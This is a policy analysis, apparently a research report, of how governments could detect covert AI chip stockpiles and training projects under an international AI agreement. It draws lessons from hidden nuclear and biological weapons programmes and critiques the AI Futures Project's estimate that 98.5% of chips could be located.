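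Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. An intercepted order could show that someone is moving chips off the books, and heavy data traffic between two unremarkable buildings would at least be a reason to investigate. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI may weaken the security of electronic communications but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. It adds that those sources could also become harder to run, because counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

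Purchases leave records with banks and suppliers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data. It cites an American case in which one bank's suspicious activity report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Tracking suppliers has also worked against weapons programmes. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme two months later.

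Financial monitoring is better suited to catching new purchases abroad than to finding an old stock of chips at home. At Epoch AI's prices, a 10-megawatt AI data centre costs about $380 million, which is hard to move unnoticed. But about two-thirds of that pays for the computing equipment, and a state that hid chips before signing a deal would already have bought them. The rest might pass between Chinese state companies through a Chinese bank, whose records American regulators have no right to inspect.

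Specialists who disappear from public work can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret bomb project. An analyst today could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing, skip conferences or leave a company without turning up at another. The group is small enough to watch, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier AI worldwide.

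When researchers stop publishing, it is a weaker clue to a secret project than it used to be, because AI companies keep much of their work private anyway. Suppose China has 10,000 AI specialists, 5% stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons, and a covert project takes another 100. An analyst would have 600 names, and only one in six would belong to the project. Thirty people leaving the same laboratory in the same month would be a much better lead.

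### What gave past programmes away

The table compares six secret programmes and one false alarm. The delay runs from the start of the work to the point when outsiders knew what it was.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | About 16 years | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years | A defector, then inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War |
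| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2001 (enrichment research from 1985) | 2002 | About 1 year (17 from 1985) | Intelligence tips and an announcement by Iranian exiles |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006–2007 | By 2009 | At most 2–3 years | Western intelligence agencies |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | About 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
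| Iraq before the 2003 invasion | No active programme | None | None | False alarm |

The start dates are less certain than the discovery dates because several come from the governments that kept the secret. Iran told the IAEA that it began building Fordow in the second half of 2007. The agency replied that satellite images showed construction there from 2006, and some earlier work between 2002 and 2004. Counting from 2002 would raise the delay before discovery to seven years. North Korea said it had started work on its plant in April 2009. But when Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in November 2010, he saw about 2,000 centrifuges installed, which suggests that its engineers had practised elsewhere first. American officials had accused the country of a secret enrichment effort as early as 2002.

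The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying case for a deal because it broke a treaty, employed tens of thousands of people and still lasted until the country collapsed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

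International inspectors were already visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the Gulf War, but they discovered its enrichment work only after the war, when they had far greater powers. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

Seeing a building was sometimes not enough to identify its purpose. American officials said in 2008 that they had noticed the building at Al Kibar in satellite images, but were convinced it was a reactor only after receiving photographs of its interior in spring 2007. Israel bombed it that September.

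Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA's routine safeguards missed. The agency later investigated undeclared facilities in Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in all but Iraq it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. How it learned of Iran's Natanz facility is disputed. Exiles announced the site publicly in August 2002, but Baker finds compelling the argument that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA.

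North Korea is a partial exception, and an encouraging one for anyone trying to account for chips. The first inspections there found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, so checking the accounts exposed a false declaration. But diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later acquired a bomb.

For the six programmes in the table, the median delay is about four years, or between seven and eight if the count for Natanz starts in 1985. Six well-known cases are not a representative sample, so these figures show only the rough scale of the delay. Delays of several years also occur between rivals that watch each other closely. Baker notes that the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile.

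These delays did less harm than they might have because enriching uranium or building a reactor takes years, so Iraq, Iran and Syria still had no bomb when outsiders found their programmes. A hidden AI project could move much faster. At realistic speeds, ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, so a search as quick as the one for Fordow could still find the project about two years after the run had finished.

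### The false alarm of 2003

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one informant, an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

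The mistake seems to have come partly from the earlier success. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, so analysts took gaps in the evidence as signs of further concealment. The same could easily happen with chips. If a ledger showed 100,000 chips missing and an informant claimed to know where they were, the ledger and the informant would seem to confirm each other, even if the shortfall was an accounting error and the informant was lying.

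An inspection can settle such a claim with little effort if both governments will accept the answer. In 1999 American inspectors visited a suspect underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and found empty tunnels. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and two weeks before the invasion the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right about Iraq and the intelligence agencies were wrong, the opposite of what happened at Natanz and Al Kibar.

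A legal right to inspect may not be enough to uncover a secret project. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Intelligence agencies may also hesitate to share a tip that could expose its source, which makes it hard to convince other countries.

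### The programmes missing from the record

Any list of discovered programmes has a detection rate of 100%, because it excludes programmes that nobody found. It also omits those that a government found and kept quiet about. The list tends to understate the average delay before discovery, since the longest-hidden projects are the most likely to be missing.

Baker gives two reasons to think few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both depend on others knowing about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

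The first reason is much weaker for a covert AI project. A government that had trained a forbidden model could use it for research, spying or cyberattacks without telling anyone, and announcing it would reveal the breach. Changes of leadership might still expose such projects, but probably long after the chips had worn out.

### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that can remain in a building for years. Baker describes how the IAEA sampled three suspect sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Chips leave no comparable trace, so if a state empties a data centre before inspectors arrive, they may find cooling pipes and a large power supply but no residue that proves which chips were there. Inspectors therefore need to respond faster to a tip about chips than to one about uranium.

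Other differences between chips and nuclear material favour the searchers. Advanced chips come from very few factories, while uranium sources are far more spread out, so a covert AI project would have more trouble getting new supplies. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, while enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. If the deal's control of new chips held, a project that stayed hidden for as long as the Soviet one would have to keep going for several chip lifetimes without replacements. Large clusters also need steady power, which could help reveal them, but nuclear plants left physical traces too, and several stayed hidden for years.

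Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few of them. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. It is harder to judge how much staffing would reveal. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. A project that no longer needed human experts would have fewer people who might talk, though it would still need people to install the servers and repair the cooling.

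The number of people matters less than how likely each is to talk. If each of 500 insiders had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project each year, the chance of at least one report within five years would be about 92%. The Soviet record implies much lower odds. If the biological weapons programme employed an average of 20,000 people for the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, that is one decisive defector in 320,000 person-years. At that rate, 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of producing one in five years. This estimate is pessimistic about detection, because most of the Soviet staff probably knew little of the overall purpose and few could travel. But a government hiding an AI project could impose similar conditions.

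### Making it safer to talk

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that tries to raise the odds of discovery by protecting whistleblowers who report undeclared chip clusters or the diversion of chips to secret sites. The paper argues that some insiders may speak up because they fear superintelligence, and that this possibility would deter cheating.

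Scher proposes modeling rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as do Wasil and colleagues. The commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. Rewards this large would also attract people who invent claims, as Curveball did, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone has independently confirmed the claim.

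Anonymous hotlines may not help people whose government watches their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues instead propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the other side's inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out. Employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Such visits would be impractical for all the staff of companies such as TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which have about 100,000 employees each, so inspectors would have to focus on the people most likely to know.

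A government would presumably leave a covert project's employees off the list of people it sends to meet inspectors. Inspectors could draw up their own list from publications and social media, and ask to meet specialists who had stopped publishing or posting. If the government couldn't produce them, it would have to explain why. Most of these specialists would have innocent reasons for their silence, and a short meeting might be enough to rule them out.

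A repressive state can deter sources by punishing anyone who talks, along with their relatives. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, even abroad with their families. By late January 2003 the inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Since Iraq had no active programme, fear probably explains their refusal better than hidden weapons do. Democracies punish sources too. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he told a British newspaper about its nuclear weapons in 1986.

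Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help only those who can get out. Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly order their officials to report secret projects, even those a superior has authorized. The order would be useless if China's leader were behind a secret project, but it might discourage an army unit or a company from starting one on its own.

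The monitoring itself could also become a tool of repression. A government could use a treaty as an excuse to follow its scientists, read their messages and search their homes. Scher considers whistleblower channels among the least dangerous measures in this respect. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because they could be abused.

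Governments could start using whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence almost at once, whereas monitoring devices for chips still need years of development. Baker and colleagues nevertheless rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

People outside the rival state would be safer to approach, and foreign suppliers were a weak point for several nuclear programmes. A project that used smuggled Nvidia chips would have bought them through dealers in Malaysia or Singapore, some of whom might talk for money or to avoid prison. There would be far fewer foreigners to ask about a project that used Huawei chips made in Chinese factories.

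## How far to trust the estimate that nearly all chips would be found

The case for Plan A relies on a forecast that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. But that figure comes from a narrower estimate of how many chips China could divert before a deal without giving the United States proof of the diversion.

### What the AI Futures Project estimated

The estimate comes from *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The forecasters think that by the start of the deal, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power for a covert project without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, so they see a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

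The forecasters assume that China prepares competently, starting one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expect the search to go well for two reasons. Most chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to the rest.

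In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the total at the end of 2025. That is plausible if chip sales keep growing as they have. With that total, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median estimate of about 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total. But the two countries reach their deal later that year, and the infrastructure for it isn't ready until 2030. If the world's total had doubled to 400 million by then, 1.5 million would be less than 0.4% of it, and the top of the interval would be 5.6 million H100e.

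In one branch of the scenario, China attempts a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. That is a third of the median, so anyone who treats this branch as typical will underestimate the size of a covert project.

The 1.5 million also makes no allowance for detection, as the AI Futures Project points out. It is what China might have on the first day, and searchers could still find some or all of it later. Averaging doesn't capture this well. If searchers had a 50% chance of finding the whole project within a few years, the average would be 750,000 H100e, but China would end up with either 1.5 million or none. Only a project spread over several sites could end up in between.

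### Whose chips the 98.5% refers to

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, first applies the 98.5% figure to all existing chips. A few paragraphs later he writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in audited data centres. The second claim is much stronger, and the AI Futures Project's interval doesn't support it.

The estimate probably comes from the top of the interval, since 100% minus 1.4% is 98.6%. That makes it cautious for the world's chips, because the median would give 99.25%. But the diverted chips would all be in Chinese hands, and China owns only a small part of the world's total. Suppose it owns a tenth, or 20 million of the 200 million H100e. If 1.5% of China's chips were missing, that would be 300,000 H100e. The forecasters' median is 1.5 million, or 7.5% of China's stock, which would leave 92.5% accounted for.

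A tenth is roughly China's present share, but its share in 2029 could be smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026. The ratio depends on which number format analysts use to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the lower figure should correspond to the eight-bit format behind the H100e. At 21 to 1, China would have about 4.5% of the two countries' total. Smuggling and some legal sales have continued, so China's real share is probably higher, but 4.5% is a useful low case.

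| Diverted | Share of the world's 200 million H100e | Share of China's stock if China owns 10% | Share of China's stock if China owns 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e (low end) | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 500,000 H100e (scenario branch) | 0.25% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 0.75% | 7.5% | 17% |
| 2.8 million H100e (high end) | 1.4% | 14% | 31% |

The United States would find 98.5% of China's chips only at the low end of the interval, where the Chinese share is a tenth. Even with the modest project in the scenario's own branch, it would find only 97.5%.

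Hidden computing power as a share of the world's total shows how a covert project would compare with the lawful projects it was trying to outrun, which is the comparison that matters most to the AI Futures Project. The share of China's stock matters for the search, because American analysts would be looking for a gap in China's accounts.

A gap of 1.5 million in a stock of 20 million would stand out only if the analysts knew the stock to within 7.5%. The invented ledger earlier had a margin of 10%, and public estimates of China's actual stock are much less certain. With errors of that size, the United States could reach 98.5% without knowing it, or stop at 90% and believe it had finished. The searchers therefore could not use their own results to confirm an estimate of how many chips a search would find.

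To collect 1.5 million H100e in its year of preparation alone, China would have to divert about one in eight of the chips it acquired that year, or find extra ones abroad. This assumes that sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, so that roughly 60% of the world's chips at any time are less than a year old. That would be 120 million H100e in 2028, and China would acquire 12 million of them if it gets a tenth. Diverting one in eight is a lot, but not absurdly so for a government that controls its own chip makers and the customers' records.

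### Diverted chips and unlocated chips

The AI Futures Project's test is whether the United States has clear evidence of a violation, which it could have without knowing where the chips are. Unlocated compute could therefore exceed the 1.4%. American prosecutors have collected a good deal of evidence that Nvidia chips reached China illegally, including a plea deal, but most of those chips have not been located. If China diverted 4 million H100e and the United States could prove it, the forecasters' interval would not cover the case, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

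The opposite error is also possible, because "unambiguous" is a demanding standard and American agencies might have strong suspicions about some of the chips inside the interval. A suspicious purchase or a worried technician could be enough for an inspection, even if neither would convince the UN Security Council.

The gap in an American ledger would include lost chips and counting errors as well as whatever China had hidden. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% is for deliberate diversion, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the whole gap inspectors would face.

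A similar-sounding figure needs the same care. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report the claim that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that a country could declare. The claim describes where chips are today, when few owners have a reason to scatter them. It helps explain why verification might be cheap, since inspectors could cover almost everything by visiting a limited number of big sites. But the figure counts sites that a country could declare, whether or not it does, so it would still be true if a country left a large site off its list.

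Reaching any figure near 98.5% would depend mostly on declarations. Outsiders can trace about 78% of the world's AI computing power to an owner. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres located only 15% in the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and had reached 46% by December 2026. These figures don't count directly against the forecast, because the companies and governments in question have not yet had to report anything. If every country declared honestly, the located share could jump to nearly 100% within weeks, without any satellite images. The last few percent would be hard to find in a country that declares dishonestly, and the public figures for the whole world provide almost no evidence about how much of it would be found.

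### A year's notice and a competent search

The estimate assumes one year's preparation, though China could start as soon as its leaders thought a deal was possible. The AI Futures Project published its proposal in July 2026, about three years before the deal in its own scenario. But an early start may help China less than one would expect, because chip supply grows so quickly. If China diverts the same share of its new chips each year and supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the second-to-last year adds only 40% as much as the last year, and the year before that adds 16%. Starting three years ahead would then raise the total from 1.5 million to about 2.3 million H100e.

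This calculation leaves out what China could do with the extra time besides collecting chips. A slower diversion might leave weaker traces in each year's records, but there would also be more time in which someone might reveal it.

American competence is the more doubtful assumption. Alexander acknowledges that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while other countries have to behave believably. The AI Futures Project likewise predicts only what Plan A would do once governments had adopted it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's creators give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The interval therefore describes a deal that American officials run well, though this isn't a flaw in the estimate.

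Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers diverted the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, about 3.3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even the low end of its range, 290,000, was a little over 1.4%. Smugglers had therefore probably diverted a larger share of the world's chips than the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval, even though American law already prohibited it.

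There are fair objections to this comparison. The smuggling took more than a year, and for much of that time American enforcement was weak in ways Plan A would correct. The world's stock is also growing so fast that the same 660,000 H100e would be only 0.33% of the scenario's 200 million. To divert 1.5 million in a year, China would have to acquire more than twice the whole smuggled stock in perhaps half the time, under much closer watch. Still, the comparison suggests that the forecast's low figures depend heavily on the assumption that enforcement will be competent, and less on any natural difficulty of moving chips.

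The United States doesn't seem ready to meet that assumption. A 2026 report by IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of monitoring AI computing power without the other side's help. This suggests that IFP doesn't think a sufficient system already exists, though agencies may have abilities that think tanks don't know about.

The upper end of the 80% interval is 1.4%, which would normally mean a 10% chance that China diverts more than that. But if there is a one in three chance that American officials do the job badly, and China then has a 50% chance of diverting more than 1.4%, the overall chance rises to about 23% (two-thirds of 10% plus one-third of 50%). These odds are invented to show how much the assumption that officials do the job well could matter. A government deciding whether to sign would need to replace them with estimates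 based on the officials it has.

### What it means when several searches find nothing

The forecasters expect American agencies to search for a covert project by comparing sales records, studying satellite images and looking for informants. If all of these methods found nothing, that would be evidence that there was nothing to find, and its strength would depend on whether the methods fail for different reasons.

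Suppose each of three methods would detect 60% of covert projects. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss a project is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But if all three methods miss the same projects, together they miss 40%, the same as one method alone.

Bayes' rule turns these miss rates into the chance that a silent country is hiding something:

*chance of a hidden project = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)*

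Suppose an analyst's prior, the chance they gave to a hidden project before the search, is 50%. When three methods find nothing, that chance falls to 6% if the methods are independent, but only to 29% if they fail together.

| Chance of a hidden project before the search | After silence, if the methods are independent | After silence, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% | 29% |
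| 80% | 20% | 62% |

The calculation assumes that an honest country never sets off an alarm. If each method gave a false alarm in 20% of honest countries, the absence of alarms would be less reassuring. If a hidden project were initially as likely as not, its probability after no alarms would be 11% with independent methods and 33% with methods that always gave the same result.

Real methods would fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. For example, a quarter of covert projects might be hidden so well that none of the three methods can find them, while each method independently finds 80% of the others. Each method alone would still detect 60% of all projects, but the three together would miss 25.6%. If there were a 50% chance of a hidden project beforehand, there would still be a 20% chance if all three methods found nothing. Adding a fourth or fifth method with the same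 weakness would barely help, because it would also miss the well-hidden quarter.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining methods raises the chance of detection when the methods are independent of each other, but many of the methods available for China share weaknesses. Export licences, customs data and Nvidia's customer records all miss chips that Huawei made and sold inside the country. Satellite images, thermal cameras and electricity records all work less well on small sites. An informant inside Huawei, or a technician at a small site, could reveal what a whole group of technical methods had missed, so a modest improvement in human sources might be worth more than a large improvement in trade records.

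If American analysts estimate China's stock from the same sales figures that they later use to trace the chips, any batch missing from those figures will be missing from both the expected total and the search list. The number of chips found will then match the expected total, and the search will look complete without that batch. An independent check would need different data, such as factory records of wafers and memory, which analysts could compare with the number of declared chips.

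### Disagreement about the forecast

The AI Futures Project says in its suggestions for further work that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". It thinks further effort could improve the analysis significantly, and it lists as an open question whether governments or companies could do something soon that would make covert projects much less viable. The team's disagreement is a reason to treat the ends of the interval as approximate. For example, if one forecaster had set the upper limit at 0.8% and another at 3%, a compromise near 1.4% would describe neither view.

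The forecasters' record is a good reason to take the project seriously on how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden chips. Alexander credits Kokotajlo with unusually accurate predictions about AI between 2021 and 2025, and the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Forecasters of AI progress can correct their mistakes because they see new models every few months, but nobody has yet published a count of hidden chips that they could have checked their estimates against.

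Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They expect the search to become intractable before the other parts of enforcement do. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs, and better hardware fits the same power into smaller buildings. Training methods that need less data traffic between sites also make it easier to spread a project across several sites. If a search located 98.5% of chips on the first day, the missing 1.5% could therefore be tolerable at first but become more useful to China every year, even if it acquired no new chips.

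They estimate that about a million of the world's chips may remain unaccounted for, which is 5% of the public count and more than three times the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a chip with no known owner is usually one that a small company bought without announcing it. But investigators would have to rule out roughly a million of these ordinary chips before they could say that only 1.4% was left.

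It is hard to say how far the two sides disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten give no percentage for what a search would find, and they acknowledge large uncertainty about deliberate concealment, which is the subject of the forecast. They also think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve with all their methods together. The AI Futures Project had to give a number anyway, because planning requires one.

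One reply to the pessimists is that the amounts in the forecast are too large for a few small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but a project with 1.5 million H100e would need between 15 and 150 sites of that size. Its chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts in total at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or about 3.1 gigawatts at that of Huawei's chips in Horinger, although chips made in 2029 should need much less. If searchers had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 15 sites, they would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. Needing so many sites would make a project at the top of the forecast's range easier to detect, but 200,000 H100e, at the bottom of the range, might fit into two. In either case, finding one site would prove a violation without revealing the rest.

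Another reply is that a hidden project would probably fail even if it stayed hidden. The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and advancing fast enough to win, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. The forecasters conclude that China would not find it worth trying. But this figure is the product of two chances, and little can be inferred from it about either one. A 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of moving fast enough would give 7.5%, and so would 10% and 75%. The figure may be a sound argument for the deal, but it is not good evidence that searchers would find the chips.

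The same reader objects that China might gain from cheating even if its covert project never won, because the deal would slow American AI companies while the secret project continued. This seems right, and it is a reason for analysts to start with a higher prior chance of a hidden project. But Alexander notes that China is behind in the race and would benefit from an enforced tie, which it could lose if the project were discovered and the United States returned to full speed. Whether China took that risk would depend partly on what its leaders believed about American searches, so an exaggerated reputation for finding chips might deter some cheating.

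The forecasters' long-run confidence depends heavily on tools that don't yet work well enough. In their scenario, both governments are very sure by 2040 that no covert project exists, largely because of reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can check confidential records without revealing their contents. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on both tools, though it recognises that lie detectors could help a government or company gain power over others and would want them developed openly. Baker and colleagues advise against developing lie detectors at all.

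Such tools would help most with the weakness the present methods share, because an official who knows about a secret site knows about it regardless of whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei or how small the building is. China would still have to let American inspectors question the right officials. Until the tools exist, the United States would have to rely on the records, images and informants it has now during the early years of a deal, when the hidden chips would be newest.

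## What the unlocated chips could be used for

Whether a hidden stock of chips is large enough depends on what it is used for. Half a million H100 equivalents might need years to train a model as good as the best lawful models of 2029, but they could start running copies of a stolen model almost immediately.

### From missing chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

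*operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

The covert project in Plan A's own branch has 500,000 H100e, somewhat less than Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the sixteen-bit number format, which is more precise than the eight-bit format but half as fast. If the 500,000 ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

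*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the hidden chips could do about 85 times as much. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and AI companies rarely publish the size of their newest runs, so the largest data centres are a better guide to 2026. On the same assumptions, the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, and the hidden project would need 220 days to match that. So 500,000 H100e is probably enough for a training run near the frontier in late 2026.

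It would be much less impressive in 2029, when, in the scenario, the world has ten times as many chips as at the end of 2025. For a sense of scale, a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives 4 × 10²⁸ operations for the development of Agent-5, one of the most advanced of the fictional AIs in *AI 2027*. The 500,000 H100e would need more than six years to perform that many operations, and the 1.5 million in the forecasters' median estimate would need about two.

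Even these times are optimistic for the project, because they assume that it uses every chip for the one run and none for experiments, and that utilisation stays at 40% even if the chips are spread over many sites.

### Training, running copies and automating research

A small stock of chips is least suited to training a new frontier model, because frontier models keep advancing. Running an existing model takes far less computing power. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each word fragment it writes, which takes about two trillion operations. An H100 running at 10% of its sixteen-bit speed could then write 50 fragments a second, faster than most people read. A model that large doesn't fit on one chip, so groups of chips would serve many copies at once, averaging about one copy per chip. The 500,000 H100e could therefore keep roughly 500,000 copies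 running day and night. For comparison, ChinaTalk estimated that serving all the users of China's AI services used 237,000 H100e.

Separate copies also need to exchange little data, so spreading them over small sites reduces efficiency much less than it does in training. A hundred H100e in a shipping container could run about a hundred copies and leave no distinctive trace outside.

What the copies could do depends on the model. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. An AI system from the company XBow had found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a public leaderboard. A few thousand chips might be enough for a government that wanted such a model for spying or sabotage.

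Automating AI research takes a capable model and spare chips. Some chips would run copies of the model, which would propose ideas and write code, while others would test the results. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether this could become a runaway loop, in which better AI software speeds up the research that improves it. Progress accelerates if software quality doubles more than once each time research effort doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once. They also consider whether a shortage of chips for experiments, or the time needed to train each new system, would hold the loop back. A shortage of chips would constrain a covert project much more than a lawful one.

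| Use | What it needs | Prospects with 500,000 H100e in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Enough operations to match lawful projects | Poor: six years or more for 4 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Running copies of an existing model | The model's weights, meaning its trained parameters | Good: about 500,000 copies of a very large model |
| Automating AI research | A capable model and chips for experiments | Uncertain: about 0.5% of the computing power that lawful research uses |

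The last row follows from the forecasters' assumption that about half of the scenario's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development.

### Why the forecasters expect a covert project to be slow

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower its rivals. The forecasters reason that computing power drives AI progress, that a covert project would have a tiny share of it, and that the deal would leave few new algorithms to copy.

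In the scenario, the pause begins in early 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence. One reader was baffled that a covert project would need ten years to do one year's work.

The gap in computing power can explain most of this. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (the runaway loop) about five times as fast. Suppose the leading lawful project has 20 million H100e for research, a fifth of the scenario's total for that purpose. If the same rule works in reverse, a covert project would take this long to do what the lawful project could do in a year at full speed:

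| Hidden stock | Share of the lawful project's 20 million H100e | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e (scenario branch) | 2.5% | About 13 years |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 7.5% | About 6 years |
| 2.8 million H100e (high end) | 14% | About 4 years |

The forecasters' model is more detailed than this calculation and may include other things that slow a covert project, such as a shortage of researchers. Still, the calculation suggests that the decade depends heavily on the project's size. A decade fits the branch's 500,000 H100e much better than the median of 1.5 million.

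Rodriguez and Cox report a related claim from Daniel Kokotajlo's interview, that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the lawful projects. That is very likely true while the lawful projects are advancing. But in Plan A they reach about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause there for years while researchers work on safety. A slower project that didn't stop could overtake them during the pause, which is one of the forecasters' reasons for wanting it to end by about 2040.

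### Leaked algorithms, stolen models and a late start

Plan A would require companies to publish all their AI research, so a covert project could read it. To make this harmless, the plan would steer companies towards progress that comes from more chips rather than better algorithms. A project without many chips gains little from a technique that works only at a large scale. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Some other advances, such as huge libraries of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware, are hard to copy from a paper.

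Davidson points to a gap in this defence. Companies could still research new algorithms, and the body that runs the deal would decide which were too dangerous to use. Because the research is public, a covert project could also read about the banned techniques and use them. If they made its chips ten times as productive, 500,000 H100e would do the work of 5 million, and the 13 years in the table would shrink to less than three. No source gives a good estimate of how much the banned techniques would add, but their effect matters more to the covert project's speed than having a few hundred thousand more or fewer chips.

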